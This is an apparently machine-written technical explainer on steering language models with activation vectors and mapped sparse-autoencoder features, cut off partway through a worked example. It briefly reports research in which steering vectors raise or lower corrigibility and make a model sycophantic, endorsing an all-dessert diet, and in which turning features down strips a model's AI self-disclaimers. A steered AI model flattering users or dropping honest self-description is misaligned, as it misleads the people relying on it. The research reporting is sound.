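# Steering Language Models Along Named Concepts Without Labelled Concept Data

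## What steering is and where the labels normally come from

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it or rewording the prompt. While the model generates text, an engineer adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the numbers the model is computing. This shifts the output toward a chosen concept, such as cheerfulness or weddings. Researchers normally compute the vector from texts labelled for that concept. Newer work tries to avoid using labelled texts, mostly by borrowing vectors from another model whose internal features already have names.

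### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. It turns each token into a list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers, each of which changes the numbers. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token. In GPT-2-XL, a model that early steering work often used, an activation has 1,600 numbers.

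In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer takes a token's list of numbers as input and adds its output to that list. The list is therefore a running total of the token's starting numbers and the output of every layer so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next.

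Steering depends on this additive design. If an engineer adds a vector midway through the model's layers, later layers process it as they would the output of an earlier layer. This changes the scores and therefore the next token, which becomes part of the text the model continues from. The model's weights don't change, so the effect disappears once the engineer stops adding the vector.

### The usual recipe, with numbers

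Suppose a toy model's activations have only three numbers, and the concept is weddings. Two texts about weddings give the activations (4, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 0), which average to (3, 1, 1). Two texts about other things give (1, 3, 2) and (1, 1, 0), which average to (1, 2, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the steering vector, (2, −1, 0).

To steer, the engineer multiplies the vector by a number, the steering strength λ, and adds it to the activation. With λ = 2, an activation of (0, 3, 1) becomes (0, 3, 1) + (4, −2, 0) = (4, 1, 1). Suppose this happens just before the model scores its vocabulary, and that the score for "bride" is the first number and the score for "pursuant" is the second. Before steering, "pursuant" wins by 3 to 0. Afterwards "bride" wins by 4 to 1. In general:

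v = (average activation of texts with the concept) − (average activation of texts without it)

steered activation = activation + λv

The third number varied from text to text, but equally on both sides, so averaging cancelled it out. The second number did differ between the two sides. If it happens to track formality, this vector has the unintended effect of also making the text less formal, because the wedding texts were less formal than the others.

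### Where the recipe came from

*Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) traces the idea to 2019, when Subramani and colleagues studied LSTMs, the networks that transformers later replaced. They found that adding one vector could make an unchanged model reproduce almost any sentence they chose. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) introduced the term "steering vector" and showed the same result for GPT-2. Each vector in that paper was specific to one sentence, and finding it took an optimisation run that adjusted its values to make that sentence as probable as possible.

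The 2022 work also contained the first difference-of-means steering for a concept. The researchers averaged the vectors of positive Yelp reviews and subtracted the average for negative ones. In one of Subramani's examples, adding the resulting vector to "the desserts were very bland" changed nothing at strengths of 0.5 and 1.0, but at 1.5 the desserts became "very tasty". Steering a positive sentence in the negative direction eventually produced "taste is bitter taste is bitter". This pattern, in which steering has no effect when it is too weak and breaks the text when it is too strong, recurs throughout the field.

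Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, computed steering vectors without optimisation. They ran two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", through the model and subtracted one set of activations from the other. With the resulting vector added, the model continued the prompt "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." Adding a weddings vector at the best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%.

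A single pair of prompts requires almost no labelled data, but it is not always enough. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, objected that the one-pair method fails for some behaviours and is sensitive to the choice of prompts. They used hundreds of pairs. Each pair was one multiple-choice question with "A" appended to one copy and "B" to the other, where one letter showed the behaviour and the other its opposite. They recorded the activation at the answer letter, took the difference within each pair and averaged the differences. This gives the same vector as averaging the activations for each kind of answer and subtracting one average from the other. During generation, they added this vector at every token after the user's prompt.

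Even with clean pairs, the results were uneven. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to let people correct or change the system) raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83. Adding the sycophancy vector was meant to raise the average probability of the sycophantic answer but lowered it from 0.63 to 0.60. The 7B model, however, did become sycophantic in free text when steered, endorsing a proposal to eat only dessert.

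Most later methods are variations on this. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), they differ mainly in the number of contrast examples, the layer and token position, and any further linear transformation of the result. Some shift individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Others replace the average difference with the axis along which the differences vary most.

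### What the labelled texts cost

Computing the vector takes little time. Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on one graphics processor. Obtaining the texts is harder. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues argue in *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts* that pairs differing in exactly one concept take enough effort to obtain that they slow steering research down.

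That complaint is weaker now that language models write the texts. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write 136 to 171 texts per concept to build ordinary steering vectors, which they compared with their own label-free method. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote five pairs of opposed system prompts, the model to be steered produced 400 responses to them, and responses were kept or discarded based on a rating from 0 to 100. None of this takes much effort for one concept, but someone has to think of each concept in advance, build its dataset and check that the texts show it. Each new model adds more work. The *Neural Transparency* procedure needs a new batch of responses, because they come from the steered model itself. Fixed texts can be reused, but an engineer still has to run them through each new model, because a vector from one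 model has no meaning in another model's coordinates.

Steering also suffers when a vector is built from too few texts. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) varied the number of examples used to build a "vegan" persona vector. Vectors from small datasets worked best at low steering strengths, while those from larger datasets kept improving as the strength rose.

The more serious limit is that the vector picks up whatever else separates the two sets of texts. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) created this problem deliberately in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. For ten concepts, they built training sets in which about 90% of the examples came from one topic, and computed each vector as the concept's average minus the average over all concepts. The vector's cosine similarity with the topic direction reached 0.849, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no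 relation. The steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Subtracting the topic direction raised the score to 0.583, so the topic had caused the drop. For real data, where the unwanted direction is unknown, they suppress whatever the target concept shares with other labelled concepts. This works well, but it needs labelled texts for those other concepts too.

Random errors do much less harm than systematic ones. If a fraction p of the pairs have their labels swapped, those pairs contribute −v instead of v, and the average is (1 − p)v − pv = (1 − 2p)v. At p = 0.2 the vector points in the same direction but keeps only 60% of its length, which a larger λ can make up for. If the bad pairs instead show some other behaviour with vector w, the average is (1 − p)v + pw, which points in a different direction, and changing λ can't correct that.

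Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, observed both patterns with 800 training pairs per behaviour. Steering still mostly worked when 10 to 20% of the data was corrupted. Swapped labels mainly shortened the vector, while pairs taken from another behaviour changed its direction, and the steered model began to show that behaviour too. Limited coverage is another source of bias. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) points out that a small training set may miss many of the situations in which a behaviour occurs.

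### Features without labels: sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It converts each activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original activation from the nonzero ones. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and having few nonzero numbers, and it uses ordinary text with no labels.

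Each entry in the long list is a feature, and each feature has its own direction in the model's activation space. The SAE rebuilds an activation by multiplying each active feature's direction by that feature's value, summing the results and adding a constant. For a sentence about a bride in London, the sum might be 5 times the direction of a feature active on wedding texts plus 2 times the direction of a feature active on texts about London, plus the constant. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used an SAE with 131,072 features for Llama-3.1-8B to clean up labelled vectors. The method finds the features that best separate texts with and without the concept, then amplifies those features before averaging. For difference-of-means vectors, this raised steering success by 2 to 16 percentage points across six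 concepts.

An SAE can also replace the labelled texts. Its features are at first identified only by index numbers. People or, more often, automated labelling tools then give them short descriptions, so anyone who wants to steer toward a described concept can look up its direction. In the best-known case, researchers turned up a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's answers shifted toward the subject of the bridge.

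Joshi and colleagues warn that a single SAE feature can mix several concepts, so steering with it may change unintended properties. An SAE also fits only one layer of one model, and Puri and colleagues note that training it, describing its features and checking the descriptions typically means processing billions of tokens. They propose doing this work once, for one model, and using its SAE and described features as a concept atlas, a reference space for other models. The model to be steered, called the subject model, then has no SAE of its own, and a matrix called the map carries directions into it from the atlas.

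### Two hypotheses behind the shortcut

For the shortcut to work, concepts must lie along directions, and different models must arrange them in similar ways. Both are hypotheses.

The linear representation hypothesis says that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises it as h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where the activation h is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present. If the hypothesis holds, adding another concept's vector to h adds that concept.

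*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, so the direction to the next day depends on the current day, and no single vector means "one day later". The weak version has many supporting cases, including sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, but it is so loose that hardly any result could refute it. A finding about one concept in one model is also little evidence about another concept or another model. The theoretical results the survey reviews apply only to the last layer, whereas steering usually happens in the middle ones. However, steering doesn't require the general hypothesis to hold. It only requires the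 chosen concept to have a usable direction at the chosen layer of the model, which can be tested by trying to steer with it.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) conjectured in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data and for different tasks converge on one statistical model of the world as they grow. The name refers to Plato's cave, with training data as the shadows and the world as the objects that cast them.

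Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) have since weakened the claim in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They showed that common similarity measures rise with model size even for unrelated representations. Correcting for this removed most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry but left agreement about neighbourhoods, meaning which items lie near which others. Their main comparisons are between image models and language models, so the results do not settle how well two language models line up, but they make it unsafe to assume that one model's space is a rotated copy of another's. Puri and colleagues take both hypotheses as motivation, but their method requires only that the fit between one subject model and one atlas hold up when tested.

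### What "without labelled concept data" means

"Without labelled concept data" means only that computing a concept's direction doesn't require anyone to collect, write or mark texts as showing or not showing that concept. Fitting the map still takes a large body of text, which both models process, but this text is generic and unlabelled.

The process still uses labels. Someone has already trained the atlas's SAE and described its features, and those descriptions serve as labels for many concepts and subject models. If no atlas feature matches the concept, the lookup returns nothing. Puri and colleagues also let users define a concept by running example texts through the atlas's model. That variant falls outside the definition because the texts are chosen for the concept, even though the subject model never processes them. The definition covers only how the direction is made. Testing the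 direction still requires a human or machine judge to decide whether the steered outputs express the concept.

The experimenter first chooses a concept and writes it as a concept query, a vector over the atlas's described features. They then run the same text through both models to fit the map, use the map to convert the query into a direction in the subject model, and add that direction during generation at several values of λ. They count how many outputs shift toward the concept and compare this with the count for a native steering vector, which is computed inside the subject model from labelled texts. They also check what else the steering changed.

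## Choosing named concepts and turning them into a query

Puri and colleagues built their concept atlas with pretrained SAEs from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google released for its open Gemma 2 models. They used two sizes, with 16,384 and 65,536 features, both trained on the residual stream at layer 20 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, the smallest of these models.

The smaller atlas describes feature 13419 as "Chess-related terminology and figures" and feature 5095 as "Dream-related phenomena and vivid experiences". An engineer who wants to steer toward chess without labelled texts must rely on these descriptions alone. If one is wrong, the engineer may not find out until the steered text comes out wrong.

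### How a language model writes the descriptions

The descriptions come from *FADE*, an earlier project by an overlapping team. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) ran about 89 million sentences from the Pile, a large public text collection, through Gemma and the SAE. For each feature, they kept the 1,000 sentences with the highest peak activation and drew between 5 and 50 of them at random, instead of taking the very highest, to guard against outliers.

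A second language model, the explainer, received these sentences with curly brackets around the activating words, and extra brackets where the activation was strong. It had to state in a short phrase what the bracketed words had in common, or answer "NO CONCEPT FOUND". One worked example in the prompt has three unrelated sentences with brackets around "all", and the correct answer is "Presence of the word 'all'".

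Finding the top sentences for the smaller SAE took 524 GPU hours, or $524 at the team's price of a dollar an hour. The explainer cost a few dollars per thousand features.

### How good the descriptions are

*FADE* is mainly a method for scoring descriptions. It has four scores, each from 0 to 1.

For clarity, a language model writes new texts that fit the description, and the researchers check whether these activate the feature more than random sentences do. Take every pair of one written text and one random sentence, and let p be the share of pairs in which the written text gives the higher activation. Then

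clarity = |2p − 1|

A description no better than a coin flip scores 0, and one that separates the two groups perfectly scores 1.

Responsiveness applies the same formula to real sentences. The researchers drew sentences across the whole range of activation strengths, and a language model judged which expressed the concept. Purity uses the same judged sentences and drops when the feature also activates strongly on sentences without the concept.

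Faithfulness is the only score that involves steering. The researchers set the feature to various multiples of its highest observed activation, let Gemma continue 50 text samples, and had a language model count the continuations that expressed the concept. If 10% do so with the feature switched off and 25% do at the best setting, the score is (0.25 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or about 0.17. Puri and colleagues later used nearly the same measure, multiplied by 100, for mapped directions.

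These are the averages for 1,000 random features from each SAE. Neuronpedia is a public website that hosts SAE features with machine-written descriptions.

| Descriptions | Features in SAE | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FADE* | 16,384 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| *FADE* | 65,536 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Neuronpedia | 16,384 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
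| Neuronpedia | 65,536 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

The larger SAE scores lower throughout. The FADE team suspect that it divides concepts too finely for the explainer to describe the differences well. A larger SAE therefore offers more concepts to choose from, but their names are less reliable.

In one error, a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" was described as just "belt", so texts about trouser belts fail to activate it. Another feature responds to "each" and also to many unrelated words. Other descriptions are far too broad, or cover only the main one of several unrelated things a feature responds to. The team also warn of a language bias, in which an explainer may mention the language of a German-only feature, for example, but describe the equivalent English-only feature by its topic alone.

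The low faithfulness scores matter most for steering, and better wording doesn't seem to raise them. Replacing GPT-4o mini with the stronger GPT-4o as explainer slightly improved clarity, responsiveness and purity, but faithfulness stayed at 0.17. In another comparison, describing each feature by the ten words its direction most promotes raised faithfulness from 0.21 to 0.29 but lowered clarity from 0.57 to 0.38. So what activates a feature can be quite different from what it promotes, and the atlas describes what activates it.

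### Three ways to build a query

A concept query has one number for each atlas feature, so 16,384 numbers for the smaller atlas, nearly all of them zero.

The simplest way to build a query is to read the feature descriptions, pick the relevant features and set their entries to 1. Puri and colleagues combined related features to get a more robust direction. For "dogs and cats", they set four entries (1089, 6772, 12082 and 13747). They used two features for "London", 25 for "gardening" and 34 for "driving and cars".

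One bad feature description distorts a query less when the query has more features. Puri and colleagues divide a query by its length before mapping it, so each of n equally weighted features gets a weight of 1/√n. That is 0.5 for each of the four "dogs and cats" features and 0.2 for each of the 25 "gardening" features. If one "dogs and cats" feature is wrong, the query's cosine similarity to a version with only the three correct features is √(3/4), or about 0.87. If one "gardening" feature is wrong, the similarity to a version with only the 24 correct features is √(24/25), or about 0.98.

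Long queries have a different weakness in that they include looser matches. Feature 2942 appears in the queries for science fiction, smart devices and video games. Feature 9839 appears in those for gardening and sleeping. The published lists give only feature numbers, but a feature for the word "bed" would explain the overlap between gardening and sleeping.

Some independent evidence supports combining features. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, studied methods that rank SAE features by how differently they activate on two sets of labelled texts and then steer with the top-ranked ones. They kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from ranks 50 to 150. Some of these random mixtures steered better than the top 100. They attribute this to SAEs often splitting one concept over several similar features, some of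 which rank low even though they are just as useful for steering.

They then added the nearest neighbours of the top-ranked features, weighted by similarity. This helped in every comparison, though often by less than a percentage point. The largest gain was in reducing toxic text from Llama 2 7B, where the success rate rose from 80.8% to 85.3%. Their ranking needs labelled texts, but finding a feature's neighbours doesn't, so someone picking atlas features by description could use the same step to find relevant features whose descriptions they had overlooked.

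Another way to build a query is to search the feature descriptions. An embedding model turns a typed request and all the descriptions into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The query entries for the closest descriptions are then set to 1 or to their similarity scores. This saves reading thousands of descriptions, but it depends on them just as much. A request for "clothing accessories" could easily return the "belt" feature.

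Finally, one can run example texts through Gemma and average the resulting atlas activations, optionally subtracting the average for other texts. Unlike the other two ways, this requires labelled concept data, and the example texts may share an unrelated topic, but the query no longer depends on the descriptions.

Puri and colleagues used example texts to build the queries in their comparison with native steering vectors. The comparison therefore tests how well the map preserves a direction, but not whether descriptions are good enough to choose the features.

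### Features that detect and features that act

SAE training does not require a feature to have a clear effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which mainly track patterns in the text so far, from output features, which mainly raise the probability of particular next words.

To tell them apart, they multiply a feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to score its vocabulary, and take the 20 tokens with the highest scores. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are among these 20. For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and push the feature hard. They then look at whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest:

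P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

output score = P after the push − P before it

A feature at layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B activates on the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is close to zero. Steering with it moderately has no visible effect, and steering strongly makes the model write "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its top tokens are all forms of "hair". Steering with it at a suitable strength makes the model write "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess".

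In samples of 100 features per layer from two Gemma 2 models, few features had both high input scores and high output scores. Input features dominated the first half of the layers and output features the last third. The atlas is at layer 20, within that last third, which is a point in its favour. Features that scored high on both tended to promote words that go with the expected one. For example, a "contact" feature made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

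Dropping features with an output score below 0.01 removed about 60% of them and clearly improved steering. That test is partly circular, since it measured success by counting the same 20 tokens that define the score. A more independent test used AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades steered text on how well it expresses the concept, reads fluently and follows instructions. On an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average grade from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31.

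Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare with the lower grades that the benchmark's creators published for SAE steering. Against their own unfiltered run, the gain is a factor of 1.9 at one layer and 1.2 at the other. The filter also drops every concept whose feature fails, so the filtered average is taken over an easier set of concepts. The finding that feature selection has a large effect on SAE steering still holds. However, someone who wants one particular concept may only learn from the filter that the concept's feature is useless.

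### When a pushed feature does something unexpected

A feature may have a strong effect that doesn't match its description. Researchers usually check a description by pushing the feature at one typical strength and reading the result. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue that this test is not enough. They varied the strength in both directions and compared single features with groups of features and with random directions.

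One of their cases is close to the atlas. It uses feature 3997 of a 16,000-feature Gemma Scope SAE at layer 20, applied to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. Judging by the texts that activate it most, the feature represents an AI's disclaimers about itself and comparisons to humans. They generated 36 answers at each strength to prompts such as "What's a question that fascinates you?" Without steering, 97% of the answers contained a disclaimer and 6% spoke as "we". At a strength of −200, 61% contained a disclaimer and all of them spoke as "we", as in "We could say we'd go with the concept of 'generative AI'". The text was as fluent and varied as without steering.

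Turning down the disclaimer feature reduced disclaimers, as expected, but it also caused a switch to "we", which the feature's description gave no reason to expect. Turning the feature up was uninformative because almost every answer already contained a disclaimer.

The second case, a feature of the small Qwen3-1.7B model that also looked like a disclaimer feature, contradicts its description more directly. Without steering, 87.5% of answers to questions such as "Are you sentient?" contained a disclaimer. Turning the feature up cut this to 34% at a strength of 500 and to zero at 1,000. At 500, the model wrote in a contemplative voice instead ("I am deep in contemplation and introspection"). But only 12 of the 96 answers at that strength were free of heavy repetition, so part of the change comes from the text breaking down. The usual automatic check for word loops and very short outputs detected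 no damage.

Some descriptions matched the effects of steering. A Qwen feature for humans creating art behaved much as expected, with words from its theme becoming more common when it was turned up and rarer when it was turned down. The researchers also screened 50 Qwen features for the same kind of switch and found no further convincing case. They don't take this as evidence that switches are rare, because Qwen's text was already repetitive at the strengths where one could appear. It is therefore still unknown how often descriptions fail in this way.

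Their results for groups of features matter for queries because a query usually combines several features. Turning down any one of three Qwen features left recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact, but turning down all three sometimes produced recipes with the right layout and nonsense content, such as "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY". This kind of nonsense appeared in 7 of 72 outputs, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that disturbed the activations by the same amount. Five other sets of three features, pushed just as hard, produced none in 360 outputs.

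A group of features can therefore have an effect that none of its members has alone. This is partly because the combined push is larger, since adding three nearly perpendicular directions of length 1 gives a vector about 1.7 times as long. In Llama 3.1 8B, turning down a single feature with a push of matching size did about as much damage as turning down the group. Dividing a query by its length removes this size effect, but particular features may still interact badly.

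### Features for concepts and features for functions

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, asked whether a feature does the same thing every time. They distinguished value-like features, which relate to fixed information such as the country a city is in, from pointer-like features, which take part in an operation such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase. A copying feature can be important and still promote a different word in every text.

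They worked with Gemma 2 2B at layer 12 and three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 features. For each text in which a feature was active, they rebuilt the activation from the SAE twice, once with the feature and once without it, and ran both versions through the rest of the model:

effect in this text = vocabulary scores without the feature − vocabulary scores with it

They then checked whether a feature's effects in different texts pointed the same way. Few features came close to having a single consistent direction. Value-like features more often had effects that followed a pattern, but the pattern was usually spread over several directions. The effects of pointer-like features were mostly scattered.

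The two groups differ greatly in size. Depending on the SAE type, the copying task yielded 4 or 5 features and a task on made-up rules 20 to 78, while the city-and-country task yielded between 2,828 and 12,900. The last figure is about a fifth of the SAE's features, so many of them must be only loosely connected to countries. Removing a feature where it is already active also differs from steering, which adds the feature's direction everywhere. Even so, the results suggest choosing features that describe a subject, such as London or gardening, over features that describe a role in the text, such as "word after a punctuation mark". They also give another reason to combine several features, since even a factual concept is rarely represented by a single direction.

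### Describing features with verbalizers

A newer method labels a feature from its direction instead of from the texts that activate it. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which are pairs of language models. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a written description, and the other turns the description back into an activation, which shows how much the description captured. Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, later found that a verbalizer can describe an SAE feature's direction, even though it had probably never been trained on one.

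A verbalizer is built for one layer of one model. A small experiment later in 2026 tested whether a verbalizer could also describe another model's features. The experimenter fitted a linear map from Qwen2.5-7B to Gemma 3 27B on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, with a fifth set aside for testing, and used it to map 45 Qwen feature directions to Gemma. Gemma's verbalizer then described the mapped directions, and Qwen's verbalizer described the originals.

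The experimenter measured how similar each Gemma description was to the Qwen description of the same feature, and subtracted its average similarity to the descriptions of the other features. The difference was 0.16 on a cosine scale. It rose to 0.21 when the experimenter mixed each mapped direction with an average Gemma activation, to make it more like the verbalizer's usual inputs. So the descriptions carried over, but not exactly. For example, a feature that Neuronpedia labels "food and recipes" was described as being about preparing mushrooms.

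This result is encouraging for labelling a model that has no atlas of its own, but it covers only one pair of models and 45 features. It shows only that two verbalizers agree, and both could be wrong about the same feature. A verbalizer's description is also a claim about what a direction represents, and doesn't show that steering along the direction produces that concept.

### Checking a name before using it

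Most of these problems show up in quick tests on Gemma itself, before anyone fits a map.

The first step is to read sentences that activate the feature at different strengths, not only the strongest ones, since a second meaning often appears at lower strengths. The next is to have a language model write a dozen or so texts from the description and see whether they activate the feature. This would have caught the "belt" error.

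Next, we compute the output score, which takes one run of the model on a neutral prompt. If the score is near zero, we look for a similar feature with a higher score.

The next step for features that pass is to generate text at several steering strengths in both directions, along with text steered by a random direction of the same size. Reading the outputs is worthwhile because automatic checks for loops miss a lot of damage. Comparing the number of different words in steered and unsteered text catches much of what they miss.

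It also helps to have someone describe the steered text without knowing the feature's name. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used Claude Opus 4.7 to do this for their Qwen feature. Two separate runs on steered text both gave "introspective philosophical contemplation framing applied indiscriminately to any topic". Runs on the texts that activate the feature most gave "introspective self-reflection" and similar phrases. None of the runs produced "AI self-disclaimer", the feature's original name.

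The last step is to repeat the steering test with the whole query, since features that work separately can interfere with each other. These checks show only what the query does in Gemma. The map to the subject model can still change the query's meaning, as it did with the mushrooms.

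## Fitting the map between two models

A concept query has meaning only in the atlas. To turn it into a direction in the subject model, an engineer needs a matrix with one row for each feature of that model's layer and one column for each atlas feature. Puri and colleagues estimate this matrix from ordinary sentences without training either model. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) and *SPARC* instead train one dictionary of features shared by several models.

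### From sentences to two tables of numbers

The sentences come from the Pile. Puri and colleagues split its passages into sentences, dropped the shortest and longest 5%, and removed duplicates and sentences made up only of numbers or symbols. That left a million sentences averaging 30 tokens. They used half to fit the map and half to test it.

Both models process the same sentences, but their tokenizers differ. One model may treat "checkmate" as a single token while the other splits it in two, so their activations can't be paired token by token. Puri and colleagues therefore keep only each feature's highest activation in the sentence (max-pooling). If a chess feature has the values 0, 0, 7 and 2 on four tokens, its value for the sentence is 7, regardless of how the other model splits the sentence.

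Max-pooling discards the position of each peak. In "The bride moved her bishop", a wedding feature and a chess feature peak on different words, but both count as active after pooling. Such coincidences should mostly average out over hundreds of thousands of sentences. Max-pooling also ignores strongly negative values, which features of the subject model can have but atlas features never do.

The result is two tables with one row per sentence. Table S holds the subject model's features and table C the atlas features. For Llama 3.1 8B, the main subject model, S has 4,096 columns if the features come from the residual stream and 14,336 if they come from an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. The tests of the map described below use MLP features.

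For the Procrustes method, Puri and colleagues also scale each row of both tables to length 1 so that sentences that produce large activations don't dominate the fit.

### Five ways to fit the map

Each row of the map T describes one subject feature as a mixture of atlas features. Puri and colleagues compared five ways to compute T. In the formulas, ᵀ means swapping rows and columns, and S̃ and C̃ are the tables after subtracting each column's average.

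**Covariance.** An entry of T is large if the subject feature and the atlas feature rise and fall together across sentences.

T = S̃ᵀC̃

**Correlation.** This also divides by the standard deviations of the features, which the diagonal matrices D_s and D_c contain.

T = D_s⁻¹ S̃ᵀC̃ D_c⁻¹

**Linear regression.** This predicts each subject feature from all atlas features at once and minimises the sum of the squared errors.

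T = the matrix that minimises ‖S − CTᵀ‖²

**Simplified Semantic Lens** averages the atlas activations of the k sentences that most activate each subject feature. The table B contains 1/k where a sentence is among a feature's top k, and 0 elsewhere.

T = BᵀC

**Orthogonal Procrustes.** This minimises the same error as regression, but under a constraint.

T = the matrix that minimises ‖S − CTᵀ‖², subject to TTᵀ = I

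The constraint means that every row of T has length 1 and is perpendicular to every other row. When the two spaces have the same dimension, such a map can rotate or reflect vectors but cannot change their length.

To map a query q, Puri and colleagues scale each row of T to length 1, which gives T̂, and compute

s = T̂q / ‖q‖

Each number in s is the cosine similarity between the query and one subject feature's row. Scaling the rows cancels D_s, so correlation differs from covariance only in dividing by the atlas features' standard deviations. This division makes little difference for a query with a single feature.

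### How Procrustes finds the rotation

The Procrustes solution starts from the cross-product M = SᵀC, which is the covariance formula without subtracting averages. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits it into three matrices:

M = UΣVᵀ

The columns of U are patterns in the subject model, and the columns of V are the matching patterns in the atlas. Σ is a diagonal matrix of singular values, which measure how strongly each pair of patterns occurs together. The solution drops Σ:

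T = UVᵀ

Procrustes therefore keeps the matched patterns but weights them equally. Suppose there are two subject features and two atlas features, chess and dogs, and M has the rows (5.5, 4.5) and (4.5, 5.5). Its singular values are 10, for chess and dogs rising together, and 1, for the difference between them. If we used M directly and scaled its rows to unit length, "chess" would become (0.77, 0.63) and "dogs" would become (0.63, 0.77). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, so steering toward either would be almost the same. Procrustes turns "chess" into (1, 0) and "dogs" into (0, 1).

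Real data probably contain strong shared patterns of this kind. For example, a longer sentence gives every feature more chances to reach a high peak. Subtracting averages doesn't remove that effect, because sentence length varies from row to row. This may be why covariance does poorly in the tests below, though Puri and colleagues don't test that explanation.

### When the formula is exact

The SVD formula gives the exact least-squares answer for a square map, where both spaces have the same number of dimensions. The reason is visible when the error is written out:

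‖S − CTᵀ‖² = ‖S‖² + ‖CTᵀ‖² − 2 × (sum of each entry of T times the same entry of M)

T = UVᵀ maximises the last sum. With a square map, this is enough, because rotating a table doesn't change its size and the middle term therefore always equals ‖C‖². According to *Accelerated Optimization on Riemannian Manifolds via Projected Variational Integrators* (2022), the solution is unique if M is nonsingular (none of its singular values is zero).

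The atlas is wider than the subject layers, so its map T isn't square and discards some atlas dimensions. The middle term depends on which ones it discards. Nie, Zhang and Li (2017) call this the unbalanced Procrustes problem in *A generalized power iteration method for solving quadratic problem*. They solve it by repeating an SVD step, with a correction for the middle term, until the answer stops changing. They prove that the error never rises between steps and conjecture that the method finds the global optimum.

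The simple formula can be far off, even in a small example. Suppose one subject feature has the value 1 in each of two sentences, and two atlas features have the values (2, 0) in the first sentence and (0, 1) in the second. Then M = (2, 1), and the formula gives T = (0.89, 0.45). This predicts subject values of 1.79 and 0.45, with a squared error of 0.93. The row (0.5, 0.87), which also has length 1, predicts 1 and 0.87, with a squared error of about 0.02. Scaling the sentences to length 1 fixes this example but not the general problem, because some atlas features are active far more often than others.

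The SVD formula is exact for the reverse problem, though. If T maps the subject model's activations into the wider atlas, the error to minimise is ‖ST − C‖². The constraint then gives ‖ST‖ = ‖S‖, so the ‖ST‖² term is constant. Using the formula therefore means finding the best rotation of the subject model into the atlas and mapping queries with its transpose.

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) makes the problem square by adding columns of zeros to the narrower table. This solves a slightly different problem, which also penalises atlas activity that ends up in the added columns. It still gives the same T if M has no zero singular values, because the extra zeros don't change the matched patterns.

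### Mapping a query, and what a narrow layer loses

Suppose the atlas has three features (chess, dogs and London), the subject layer has two, and the fitted map is

T = (0.8, 0.6, 0)
  (−0.6, 0.8, 0)

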